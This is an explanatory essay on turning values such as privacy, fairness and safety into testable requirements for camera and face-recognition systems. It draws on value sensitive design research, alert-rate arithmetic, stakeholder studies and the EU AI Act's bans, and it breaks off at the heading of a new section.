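# Translating moral and legal values into technical specifications for computer vision systems

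## Values, requirements and the parts of a vision system

Computer vision is software that extracts information from images, such as how many people are standing on a platform, whether a driver's eyes have closed, or whose face has just passed a shop door. When the images come from video cameras, it is usually called video analytics. Proposals to use it in public places often cause arguments. Kansas City, Missouri, set off a debate over security and privacy with its plan to put facial recognition cameras on buses, as ABC News reported in *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (2026). Clients now ask designers for systems that respect privacy, equality, safety and dignity. Engineers cannot build from those words alone, so someone has to turn them into testable statements, and doing so involves many decisions.

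A city might want cameras at its summer fair to help find lost children, and want the system to "respect privacy". Few people would object to the purpose. Even Liberty, a British civil liberties group that wants police forces to stop expanding facial recognition until new laws are in place, would permit its use to search for missing people, with independent approval beforehand. But an engineer can't tell from "respect privacy" what to build, because a dozen quite different systems fit that description. The requirement may also conflict with the purpose, since the surest way to find one child in a crowd is to examine every face in it.

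### From the camera to the person who responds

The engineer's options are easier to see stage by stage, starting with the camera, whose position, lens and resolution limit every later stage. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, distinguishes a camera's field of view from its zone of recognition, the smaller space in which faces are sharp enough to match. The city can put that zone across one exit gate or across the whole fairground. It can also deliberately choose a less detailed picture. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, compares office video systems that blur the view, which favours individual privacy, with systems that show clearly who is present and what they are doing, which favours the group's awareness of its members. Blurred video of a fair would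 still allow a head count but would not pick out a particular child.

The city also has to decide how much video to store. It could keep all of it for a month, keep only the seconds around an alert, or run the software on the live picture and keep nothing. Face matching also involves storing biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions that the software computes from faces and compares in place of the pictures. Templates made by one algorithm do not work with another, so an operator who changes algorithm needs the original photographs again. This is a practical reason to keep the photographs, but keeping them reduces privacy. British police forces destroy the watchlist (the set of reference images of the people they are seeking) after each live operation, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*.

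The model is the trained program that turns pixels into an output, and the choice of output probably matters more than any other choice in the chain. At the fair, a model could count people, flag a small figure standing alone, search for a red coat and yellow boots, or compare every face with a photograph from the parents. Only the face comparison is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their bodily features with a database. The cameras can be the same in every case. Hong Kong is adding AI functions to its existing camera network to monitor crowds, read licence plates and track criminal suspects, as CNA reported in *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026).

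A face-matching model outputs a score for how similar two templates are. The score has no natural unit, and a score of 55 does not mean a 55% chance of a match. A person crossing the zone appears in many video frames and therefore gets many scores, so the engineer has to decide how to combine them, for instance by keeping only the highest. The system raises an alert when the score exceeds the decision threshold, which someone sets and can change on the day of deployment.

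The contents and recipient of an alert are both undecided. The system might show the two pictures side by side on a steward's phone, or send a location to a control room and keep a log. The last part is the human response. Its first step, which police guidance calls adjudication, is for an officer to compare the images and decide whether to approach the person. The city has to decide who does this, how long they get, and what they say to a family when the match is wrong. Time is short, because an alert is of little use once the child has walked out of reach.

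### False alerts, missed events and rare targets

A false alert is one the system raises when no real event has occurred. A missed event is a real event for which the system raises no alert. Lowering the alert threshold produces more false alerts and fewer missed events, and raising it does the reverse.

How many alerts are right depends on something else too, the base rate, meaning the share of passers-by whom the system is really looking for. Suppose 50,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those it should, and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else. These are the rates in the College of Policing's own simplified illustration, and 0.1% is also the ceiling that the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) recommends for most deployments. The arithmetic runs:

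- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50
- share of alerts that are right: 9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

So a system with a 0.1% false alert rate is wrong about 85% of the time when it raises an alert. The first figure is a proportion of the people who pass, and the second is a proportion of the alerts. Almost nobody who passes is on the list, so false alerts outnumber correct ones even when the system detects nearly all of the targets. If there were one lost child instead of ten, fewer than 2% of alerts would be right.

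Current systems do much better than 0.1%. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran a commercial system on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). The crowds included 401 recruits, who each walked through about ten times. The first three columns below give the laboratory's results, with false alert rates scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images. The last two apply those rates to the same 50,000 people and ten targets.

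| Threshold | Detection rate | False alert rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 60 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 26 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 9 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 78% |

Raising the threshold by fifteen points lowers detection by seven points and changes the alerts from mostly wrong to mostly right. Watchlist size also has a large effect. With a watchlist of 1,800 images and a threshold of 55, the laboratory expects one false alert in 57,000 passes, and about 91% of alerts in the example would be right. Under the laboratory's scaling, the false alert rate is proportional to the size of the watchlist as long as the rate is small, although the College of Policing treats watchlist size as less influential than crowd size.

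If that holds for a list of only ten photographs, a fair would hardly ever have a false alert, even at a threshold of 45, and the city could set the threshold low and miss fewer children. But this is a large extrapolation, and the rate at threshold 55 rests on seven false alerts, which three people set off. The recruits were 12 to 76 years old, and each had supplied a square-on, evenly lit photograph on the day of the walk, so the system would need separate tests with children as young as five and with snapshots from parents' phones.

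In live use, false alerts are much easier to count than missed events. BBC News reported in October 2025, in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, that London's Metropolitan Police put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. In a later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force counted 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces. The 0.1% ceiling would have allowed about 3,000. These are good results, but a system that never raised an alert would have no false alerts either. The police have no record of the wanted people the system misses, so to measure detection they have to put colleagues on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd. Either rate may also differ between groups of people.

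### From a value to a specification

A value is something there is reason to promote or respect, such as privacy or safety. Writers on design often use the word more loosely. Friedman, Kahn and Borning took it to cover whatever a person or group considers important in life, including morning tea and clean air. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, also defined values by what is important to people, but added "with a focus on ethics and morality". Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, points out a problem with the looser usage: some people find it important to treat others differently by race or gender, but that does not make discrimination valuable. What people say they care about, in a poll of a city's residents for example, is evidence about values that designers still have to weigh.

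A norm is a rule for what respecting a value involves in a given context. A design requirement is a description of what the system must do or be, precise enough to test whether the system meets it. The technical specification is the full set of requirements the engineer builds to, with thresholds, data formats and test methods. Van de Poel calls the sequence from values through norms to design requirements a values hierarchy.

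At the fair, the value might be privacy and the norm "do not identify passers-by". One resulting requirement is that the system must delete, within one second, the template of every face that matches no missing child, and never write that template to disk. The specification contains this requirement and many others, including the threshold, the lowest acceptable detection rate, the file format for parents' photographs and the hour at which staff erase the watchlist. It also describes how to check each one. For deletion, a tester could run an hour of recorded crowd video through the system, stop the video, wait a second, copy the system's disk and memory, and fail the system if the copies contain a template of anyone not on the watchlist.

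The word "privacy" does not determine whether the limit should be one second or ten, so somebody has to choose the figure and should be able to justify it. The meaning of the norm is also open to dispute. To establish that a passer-by is not the missing child, the software has to compute a template of that person's face and compare it, which may or may not count as identifying them. Testing for deletion cannot settle that question, because it concerns what the norm means. If the city decides that the comparison does count as identification, the system cannot use face matching and the engineer has to go back to searching for red coats.

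Sources differ on where norms end and requirements begin. The engineering ethics textbook *Designing for Values* classifies "the bridge should hold five times its expected load" as a design principle, one level above a requirement, because engineers can satisfy it in several ways. Under the definition given earlier, it is a requirement because an engineer can check it. The difference matters when a client and a contractor each think the other has agreed to something testable.

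Clients also ask for many things that are not moral values. The control-room staff may want a dark screen, and the maintenance firm a standard video format. Friedman and colleagues call the first a personal value and the second a convention, and reserve "moral" for matters of fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. Ignoring the privacy of the crowd is more serious than annoying staff with the wrong screen colours, because it wrongs people who had no say in the matter. Ease of use is also distinct from moral value. Friedman and colleagues borrow an example from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, of a program that checks benefit claims for fraud by asking applicants a long series of personal questions. Such a program could be very easy to use and still be unacceptable.

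Legal duties bind the designer whether or not anyone involved shares the values behind them. British forces that use live facial recognition must comply with the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010, among others. The legal and moral questions overlap heavily here, but answering one does not answer the other. When the Metropolitan Police won its case, its commissioner said the judgment confirmed that the force was acting lawfully. Liberty is calling for a new law, so a ruling under the existing ones does not resolve its demand.

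### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design was the first research tradition to develop a method for translating values into technical requirements. It treats human values as design criteria throughout development. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace its roots to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computing. That paper analysed agency, derived implications for technical features, and ended by calling for evidence about people's moral psychology. Friedman introduced the name in 1996 as the title of an article in the magazine *Interactions*.

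The method has three parts, called investigations. Conceptual investigations identify whom a system affects, which values are involved and what those values mean. Empirical investigations study those people through interviews, surveys, observation or physiological measurement. Technical investigations focus on the system itself, either analysing which values an existing design supports or hinders, or creating a new design.

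An early project on web browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows why designers go back and forth between the three. Friedman and her collaborators began with the concept of informed consent and broke it into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria and found, among other faults, that in 1999 as in 1995 both browsers accepted every cookie by default. So they redesigned the Mozilla browser to show cookies as sites set them. Evaluations during that work showed that people who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them, or start to accept and decline by rote. The five criteria had not covered this problem, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction. A steward at the fair with 59 alerts to clear, nine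 of them right, would presumably also grow numb to them or start clearing them by rote.

### Whether technology is neutral

All of this assumes that a design can serve a value better or worse before anyone has used it. *Designing for Values* calls the opposing position the instrumentalist view. On this view, a technology has no built-in values and affects values only once people use it for their own purposes. The popular version is "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." In the fair example, an instrumentalist would object that the system that finds a lost child will just as readily follow a protester, and that praise or blame belongs to whoever uses it.

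The textbook's main reply is that people design every technology and all their decisions rest on values, so the product is full of values. This is not very convincing, because an instrumentalist can accept that values shaped the design process and still deny that the product contains any. A better reply is based on what the product makes easy to do. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver, which is good for turning screws, can serve as a poker or a pry bar, and makes a poor ladle. They take a position between the extremes, holding that a technology's properties support some values and hinder others, while its actual use depends on its users' goals. Van de Poel likewise claims only that values embedded in a design are more likely to be realised in use, for example when people use the product as its designers planned.

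Designs differ in the uses they make likely, which is enough to matter to an engineer deciding what to build. A fairground system that only counts heads cannot follow a protester until someone replaces the model, whereas a system with clear video and a face matcher can do so once someone adds the protester's photograph to the watchlist. An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this and still insist, perhaps rightly, that only people are to blame for what they do with a tool.

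## Learning what people value, from the watchers and the watched

The designers of the fair's cameras need to know which values are at stake before they can write norms for them, and the obvious way to find out is to ask people. The parents of a lost child would readily explain what they want. Other people in the crowd are harder to consult, since most of them will walk past the camera once and never hear about the system.

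Value sensitive design separates direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. The stewards and control-room staff are direct stakeholders, while people who walk through the camera's view are indirect ones. Designers have often overlooked indirect stakeholders. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of computerised medical records, which designers built around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

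### Ways of asking

Stakeholder analysis usually comes first. The designer lists the groups that the system might affect and how each could gain or lose. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues also ask for a reason whenever the designer leaves a group out. The list can turn up people nobody had thought of, as when a project on a phone app for bus passengers identified the drivers as important indirect stakeholders. But the list only names roles, and a role such as "passers-by" covers a bored teenager, a shoplifter and a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, whose interests in a face-matching camera have little in common.

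Value scenarios are short stories about a system in use, written to bring out effects that a demonstration would miss, such as what happens after ten years or once every town has one. Designers can write the stories or ask the people affected to write them. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) uses unfinished stories that participants complete. In one, two parents ordering a robot nanny reach the page where they choose its personality, skin colour and gender, and the participant writes what happens next. The early trials involved six volunteers and a short workshop. Stories like these draw out values that people would struggle to name, but participants need time to write. Liao and Muller also describe a form of street theatre in which passers-by rewrite the ending of a short drama, and that would suit a camera site better.

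In a value-oriented interview, the researcher asks whether some feature is all right or not all right, then asks why, and follows up on whatever the person brings up. The researcher can also vary one thing at a time, for example by asking how comfortable people are with a search of public records by city, by neighbourhood and by home address. The method is laborious because twenty minutes of talk can fill ten pages of transcript, which somebody has to read and code.

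In Q-methodology, each participant ranks a set of statements from "most agree" to "most disagree", and the researcher uses statistics to find people who ranked them in similar ways. Van de Poel recommends it for finding the perspectives that a design should take into account. It can show, for instance, that people who dislike cameras fall into two groups, one worried about the police and the other about hackers. It does not show how common each view is, because the samples are usually small and hand-picked.

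### A camera over a plaza

*The Watcher and the Watched* comes closest to testing these methods on strangers walking past a camera. Friedman and colleagues mounted a high-definition camera on a University of Washington building, above a plaza with a fountain. A 50-inch screen in an office just below showed the live picture. The screen covered the office's window and gave almost the same view, because the team also wanted to know whether a screen could help office workers recover from stress as a window does. The camera had no security purpose.

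Staff at a card table in the plaza gave 750 people, about half of them women and 56% aged 18 to 25, a paper questionnaire explaining that the fountain was on live display in someone's office and that faces and gestures were recognisable. Respondents first noted whether this surprised them and circled words for how they felt, from "delighted" to "violated". The word "privacy" first appeared after that, in a question about whether the display violated theirs. Those who thought it did also said whether a law should restrict such displays and whether a big sign would solve the problem. Everyone then chose between two opinions, that a fountain is a public place where anyone can see you, or that it is troubling not to know who is watching. Finally, they marked seven possible locations for the picture as "all right" or "not all right".

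The news surprised 53% of respondents. About 22% called the display a violation of their privacy, and 23% found it troubling. Of the 165 people who saw a violation, 72% wanted a law and 36% (about 8% of everyone surveyed) thought the violation would remain even with a sign.

For the second study, the team interviewed 120 people, nine in ten of them aged 18 to 25, in four groups of 15 men and 15 women. One group was in the plaza (the Watched), and another sat in the office in front of the screen (the Watchers). The other two groups sat in the same office and only imagined a screen, one with the window uncovered and the other with a curtain across it. The table shows the percentage of the Watched and the Watchers who answered "not all right".

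| Where the picture appears | Survey, men | Survey, women | At the screen, men | At the screen, women | In the plaza, men | In the plaza, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, office with a window | 19 | 28 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Same building, office without a window | 21 | 35 | 0 | 27 | 13 | 29 |
| An apartment half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 0 | 53 | 21 | 47 |
| An apartment in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 0 | 53 | 27 | 50 |
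| Thousands of homes in the same city | 32 | 52 | 7 | 47 | 27 | 50 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34 | 55 | 7 | 40 | 27 | 57 |
| Millions of homes across the globe | 33 | 54 | 0 | 47 | 40 | 50 |
| *Recording the picture as well* | – | – | 53 | 79 | 60 | 93 |

Most people in the survey (61%) gave the same answer for all seven locations, with 45% approving of every one and 16% of none. The other 39% mainly distinguished between the building itself and everywhere else. In the University of Washington's summary of the study, Friedman explained that people trusted the university as a benevolent community. The number of viewers mattered less and, unexpectedly, more viewers drew fewer objections. Of the people whose answers varied, 80% objected to viewing from a single apartment half a mile away, while 66% objected to viewing from thousands of homes in the same city. One possible reason, raised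 in the interviews, is that a lone stranger who wants to watch a plaza from his apartment might be a stalker and could walk over, whereas thousands of viewers include many who could help in an emergency.

Women in the survey objected more than men to every location, and a majority of women objected to each off-campus location. Women answered much the same in every role, but men's answers varied. Hardly any man sitting at the screen objected to any of the seven locations, while men in the plaza and men in the office who only imagined a screen objected significantly more often. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, to stalking for example, and that this worry stays with them in every role. The results fit this explanation but do not test it. It is also unclear why the men at the screen were more at ease. They may have enjoyed the view, or seen that the picture revealed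 less than they had feared.

The team sorted the reasons people gave into ten categories. People who approved mostly said that they liked the display or did not mind it, that it worked like a window or a webcam, or that anyone in a public place expects to be seen. Among people who objected, the most common reason was the lack of informed consent (38%), and most who gave it wanted to be told about the camera. Privacy itself came fourth (29%), behind complaints that the technology extends what others can see and that it breaks social expectations. These percentages come from a small number of people, but they matter for design because an engineer who considered only privacy might blur the faces, which would not give many of the objectors the notice they wanted.

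### What a designer could conclude

The column of zeros is probably the most useful result for a designer. A team of men who tried the system at the screen and asked each other whether it was acceptable would have found almost no objection, while half the women in the plaza objected to showing the picture off campus. Testing a control-room product on control-room staff carries the same risk of missing objections from the people being watched. The study also supports choices such as keeping the picture in the building and putting up a sign, although the sign would leave some people dissatisfied.

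Recording is harder to judge because the interviews and the survey gave different results. Most interviewees objected to it, including nearly all the women in the plaza. The survey had three versions, with 250 copies of each. One said that the video was recorded, one said that it was not, and one didn't mention recording. The wording made little difference. The share who saw a privacy violation was 28% when the text said the video was recorded and 22% when it said it was not, and none of the other answers differed significantly. The most likely explanation is that interviewees heard recording presented as an extra step, after thinking about cameras for ten minutes or more, while survey respondents read about it as a detail in a paragraph. Designers could use this evidence either to justify recording or to forbid it, depending on which of the two studies they cited.

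These figures can't be used to estimate what share of another crowd would object. The respondents were young, on one campus, and willing to stop at a card table, and the survey missed anyone who avoided the plaza because of the camera. With 15 people in a cell, one person changes the figure by about seven percentage points. Friedman and colleagues accept that asking about privacy may have prompted concern about it, so their figures could be an upper bound. They also accept that benefits such as security got little attention. A follow-up in Stockholm found a similar pattern, which gives a little more reason to think the results hold elsewhere. But the plaza camera only showed a picture to a person, and people might judge a system that compares faces with a watchlist quite differently.

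Recent research on face recognition uses much larger samples. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, which covered awareness, acceptability and concerns across different uses. The government concluded that the public supports a specific law for these technologies but disagrees about what it should contain. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. But it would include only about 78 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and the margin for that group would be about 11 points. The Home Office also held separate discussions with under-represented groups, which is a sensible response to this problem.

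A majority of people in London have concerns about live facial recognition, including errors, racial bias, privacy and surveillance, as Jaffer reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026). Concern alone is a weak basis for a specification, because someone who worries about errors may still want the cameras, but with a higher decision threshold, while someone who worries about surveillance may want no cameras at all. Polls are good at showing that a problem exists and how widely people feel it, but a designer has to ask more questions to find out what would solve it.

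### A workshop with cards and chips

Unlike interviews and polls, workshops let participants respond to each other. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed workshop-based procedure developed at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The case study was an app that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease and advises patients to manage at home, take medication or contact a professional. The procedure is not specific to lung disease, and the team intends it for any kind of AI system.

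The researchers began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned the dilemmas they raised into three illustrated scenarios. In a two-hour pilot, participants read each scenario and considered how the app should behave and why. They wrote alone for five minutes before anyone spoke, so that confident people would not set the agenda. Discussing whether the app should treat smokers differently led participants to raise fairness, privacy and the fear of being judged. The researchers then identified ten values in the transcripts and notes: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient wellbeing, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition.

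Three people took part in this pilot, all from the researchers' own institute. The ten values therefore show that the procedure can produce values, but they reveal little about what patients care about. Ziegfeld and colleagues present the values only as an illustration and call for tests with more representative participants. They also found that people had trouble naming values and told stories instead, which the facilitator translated into value terms and, where possible, checked with them. The translation matters because the same statement can fit several values. For example, "A COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough", which refers to a lung disease, could count as concern for the health service, for the patient's independence or for the doctor's time.

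The next stage made the values specific. The team took three of them and used published research to break each into measurable "contributors", such as pain and stress for wellbeing. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had the disease then met for a second workshop, planned to last two and a half hours. They went through these steps:

1. Each person picked the contributors that mattered most, and the group agreed on three.
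2. They placed the three along an arrow on a board, with gaps to show how much more one mattered than another.
3. For every level of each contributor, on a five-point scale, they laid down coloured poker chips for the advice they would accept from the app.
4. They looked at combinations, for example when one contributor called for home care and another for a doctor.
5. They discussed exceptions, such as a pandemic.

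The results were definite enough to build on. The group added shortness of breath, which the researchers' cards had left out, and decided that when contributors pointed to different advice, the most cautious advice should apply. It refused to let staff shortages affect the advice. However, Ziegfeld and colleagues report the outcome inconsistently, listing lifestyle among the final three contributors in one passage and explaining in another why the group dropped it.

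For the fair, the chips could stand for "ignore the alert", "send a steward to look" and "stop the family at the gate", and the scales could stand for the match score and how long the child has been missing. Participants would then discuss the decision threshold without having to know the term. But three stewards would probably lay the chips differently from three fathers whom a steward had once stopped by mistake.

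### From what people accept to what is right

All these methods report what people think, and the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that this is not enough. On her account, value sensitive design cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims", in the words that Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, quote from her. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, gives the name of the underlying mistake, the naturalistic fallacy: the review describes it as overlooking that people's holding a value does not suffice to justify it. The argument can be set out in steps:

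1. Asking stakeholders reveals what they want, accept or care about.
2. Designing for values means promoting what there is reason to value.
3. The fact that people value something does not show that there is reason to value it.
4. Value sensitive design has no further standard for telling which of the reported values deserve support.
5. So it cannot tell whether its requirements serve moral values or only preferences.

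The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second and third are hard to deny. The first is a little unfair to interviews, because interviewers ask what is all right and why, and so collect moral judgements and the reasons for them. Still, a sincere moral judgement can be mistaken. In the plaza study, about a quarter of the men at the screen said that the display violated people's privacy, but none of them said that showing it in the office was wrong. They may have been right that the violation was too small to matter, but their answers cannot establish that.

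Most of the dispute is about whether the method lacks a standard. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* describes the method's starting list of thirteen values, including human welfare, privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias. The list draws on ethical theories about duties and consequences. But its creators call it incomplete, and they decline to adopt any one theory because moral philosophers disagree so much.

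Suppose a town of 10,000 people includes a minority of 800, most of whom live in one district. The council proposes face-matching cameras for that district only. The other 9,200 residents approve because the cameras would make them feel safer, and the 800 object. A representative survey of 750 residents would include about 60 members of the minority and find about 92% support. A better survey would not help, because the sample is already sound and people answered honestly. Yet the plan would treat 800 people as suspects because of where they live and who they are. The list of values does not settle the dispute either, because the majority can cite human welfare and the minority can cite freedom from bias.

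Value sensitive design does have a tool that would stop the plan. Designers who use "value dams" remove any option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object, and 8% would probably be enough. But this method ignores whether the objections are justified. If the council proposed to spread the cameras evenly over the town instead, and 8% of the majority were furious at being watched like the minority, the same rule would block the fairer plan. Interviews would do better than either the poll or the dam because they would record the most important consideration here, the complaint that the cameras treat a whole district as suspect. They would not settle how much weight the designer should give it.

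Van de Poel largely accepts the objection. He thinks designers should not take stakeholders' values at face value, but he does not want designers or their clients to decide by themselves. He proposes that people examine, possibly through collective moral deliberation, whether there are reasons for the values they have expressed, and that they stay open to values nobody has mentioned. In the town, the majority would have to explain why the cameras belong in that district and nowhere else. If they cited a higher robbery rate, the minority could ask for the figures and ask why face matching was the remedy. If they had only unease about the people who live there, the 800 would have no reason to accept that as a justification.

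This improves on counting answers, but someone still has to judge which reasons are good, and the people involved may share the prejudice that caused the trouble. Van de Poel defends the method by arguing that design takes place amid moral disagreement and uncertainty, so committing it to one moral theory would be undesirable. He also notes that other critics have accused value sensitive design of the opposite fault, assuming too many universal values.

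Several writers want value sensitive design to commit to an ethical theory. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists three prominent problems with value sensitive design, including that it fails to question stakeholders' values and that designers have no moral justification for the trade-offs they make. Kozlovski's *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) describes a version for healthcare robots that starts from the ethics of care, whose basic elements are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Conwill and colleagues start from virtue ethics, which looks at the character traits that make for a good life. In their method, the designer chooses a tradition, works out what its virtues mean for a type of product, examines existing products for features that uphold or violate them, and tests the result in interviews.

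They tried this on social media, using Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine about human dignity and the common good. They drew seven recommendations, such as preferring private chats to endless public feeds, from X, TikTok, BeReal, Gmail and Discord. They then asked 24 technologists about the good and bad effects each recommendation might have on social media, and concluded from the interviews that the recommendations on the whole expressed the intended virtues. Eighteen of the 24 were Catholic, though the team hid the names of the virtues while people gave their opinions.

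The same teaching gives a clear answer for the town. One of its principles puts the needs of the poor and vulnerable first, so if the minority is vulnerable, its needs come first despite the 9,200 votes. This is what Manders-Huits found missing. The drawback is that someone has to choose the tradition, and residents who do not share it can fairly ask why it should govern their streets. A theory that a designer states openly is at least easier to challenge than one hidden in the choice of survey questions. This seems to justify stating a theory more than it justifies letting that theory overrule everyone else.

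### Who gets invited

Deliberation can only examine the reasons that participants bring to it, so it matters a great deal who takes part. If only the council, the police and the camera supplier attended the town's meeting, they might reason carefully and still never hear what it is like to walk past a face-matching camera every morning. Van de Poel warns that some stakeholders are more visible and powerful than others, and that a negotiated compromise may suit the powerful and still be morally unacceptable. How to negotiate fairly is a separate problem, and solving it would not help people who are absent.

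Inviting one member of each group is not enough. A single resident of the watched district, facing six officials, has to speak for 800 people who disagree with each other, and may depend on the council for housing. Having participants write alone before speaking, as in the Dutch workshop, protects quiet participants from loud ones, but it doesn't help a tenant who is afraid of the landlord. Separate sessions would probably help more, because the residents could meet first and decide what to raise with the council.

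Having people switch roles can also help. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues describe a project on phone apps that let parents monitor their teenagers. Participants first took the role of a parent using the app, then of a parent whose child was friends with a monitored teenager. For the fair, a steward could spend ten minutes at the screen and then walk through the gate while the system compares their face with the watchlist. The plaza results suggest trying both orders, since sitting at the screen may itself make some people less worried.

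Some of the people on camera will never come to a consultation meeting. Young children cannot weigh up a face-matching system, tourists will have gone home, and people in hiding have good reason not to give their names. Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer proposed that design teams include a "values advocate", whose job, according to *Ethics and Values in Design*, is to discover and clarify values and deliberately build them in. An advocate could speak for absent people, but would have an obvious conflict of interest if the supplier paid their salary. Many absent people will first learn of the system when a steward asks whose child they have with them, so they also need a way to dispute it once it is running.

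## Taking requirements from law

Legislators have already made some decisions on behalf of people who will never be consulted about the fair's cameras. Their rules vary widely in precision. Some ban a capability. Others require a function or set a number. For example, a new European car travelling at 50 km/h must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. Many only set a standard, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and leave regulators, courts and technical committees to work out what meets it.

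The European Union has rules of all these types for cameras. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) came into force in August 2024 and sorts systems by risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others and does not regulate the rest. The Act does not cover British police forces, so the example now assumes that the fair is in an EU country.

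### Capabilities the law removes

Several of the practices banned by Article 5 of the Act involve cameras. Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects of certain offences. A country must pass its own law before its police can use an exception, and a judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. A lost child is a missing person, so the police at the fair could apply to search for her face. Stewards searching for her are probably outside this ban because it covers only law enforcement, but they would still be using a high-risk system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts anyone's use of biometric data to identify people.

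Article 5 also bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that targeted searches, such as for images of a specific criminal, remain possible. At the fair, this ban translates easily into a requirement that every reference photograph carry a record of which parent supplied it and when, and that the software reject any photograph without one. France used a similar method in its law on algorithmic video surveillance, which allows software to look for events such as abandoned bags but rules out face recognition.

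The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is harder to apply. Suppose a car maker plans a driver-facing camera. The safety team wants it to detect tiredness, and the marketing team wants it to detect bad moods so the car can play calmer music. The company sells the same car model to families and taxi firms.

The Commission's guidelines separate emotions from physical states. The law firm Freshfields lists anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust among the emotions, and notes that the guidelines treat inferring a person's intentions in the same way. Fatigue and pain are physical states, so a system that detects a professional driver's fatigue to prevent accidents is not emotion recognition, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains. Biometric Update adds that the software may detect a smile but may not conclude that the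 person is happy. For the taxi, this gives:

| What the camera reports | How the guidelines class it | Does the workplace ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is tired | Physical state | No |
| The driver is in pain | Physical state | No |
| The driver is smiling | Visible expression | No |
| The driver is happy | Emotion | Yes |
| The driver is angry | Emotion | Yes, unless solely for medical or safety reasons |
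| The driver means to skip the next fare | Intention | Yes |

The weak point in this scheme is the smile count, because a taxi firm that received the number of smiles per shift could work out who was unhappy without the software ever inferring an emotion. According to Freshfields, the ban is mainly meant to protect people from discriminatory and intrusive outcomes where power is unequal, and a smile count would defeat that purpose. A careful designer would leave it out, since it does nothing to prevent crashes. The safety exception covers only systems that serve medical or safety reasons alone. The marketing team might argue that it covers the music because angry drivers are dangerous, but that argument would fail once the taxi firm's managers saw the same data.

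The families are in a different position because the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasises. Other emotion recognition is generally in the high-risk category. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, "workplace" is broad enough to include virtual workplaces, and a taxi is almost certainly one. The same software in the same car may therefore be lawful when the driver is off duty and unlawful when the driver is working. Testing the software cannot show whether the driver is at work, though it can confirm that the software has no output for mood. The car maker could add a setting for business customers and trust them to use it, but removing the mood output from every car is simpler and is the only option that a tester can check without knowing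 who bought the car.

The guidelines on these bans are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the bans authoritatively, so the line between tiredness and sadness could change. Some bans also contain vague terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended Article 5 to systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The extension has applied since 2 December 2026. Even if an image generator was not intended for such images, its provider breaks the rule when they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Someone must therefore decide how well a filter has to work to count as adequate.

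### Two stewards and a log

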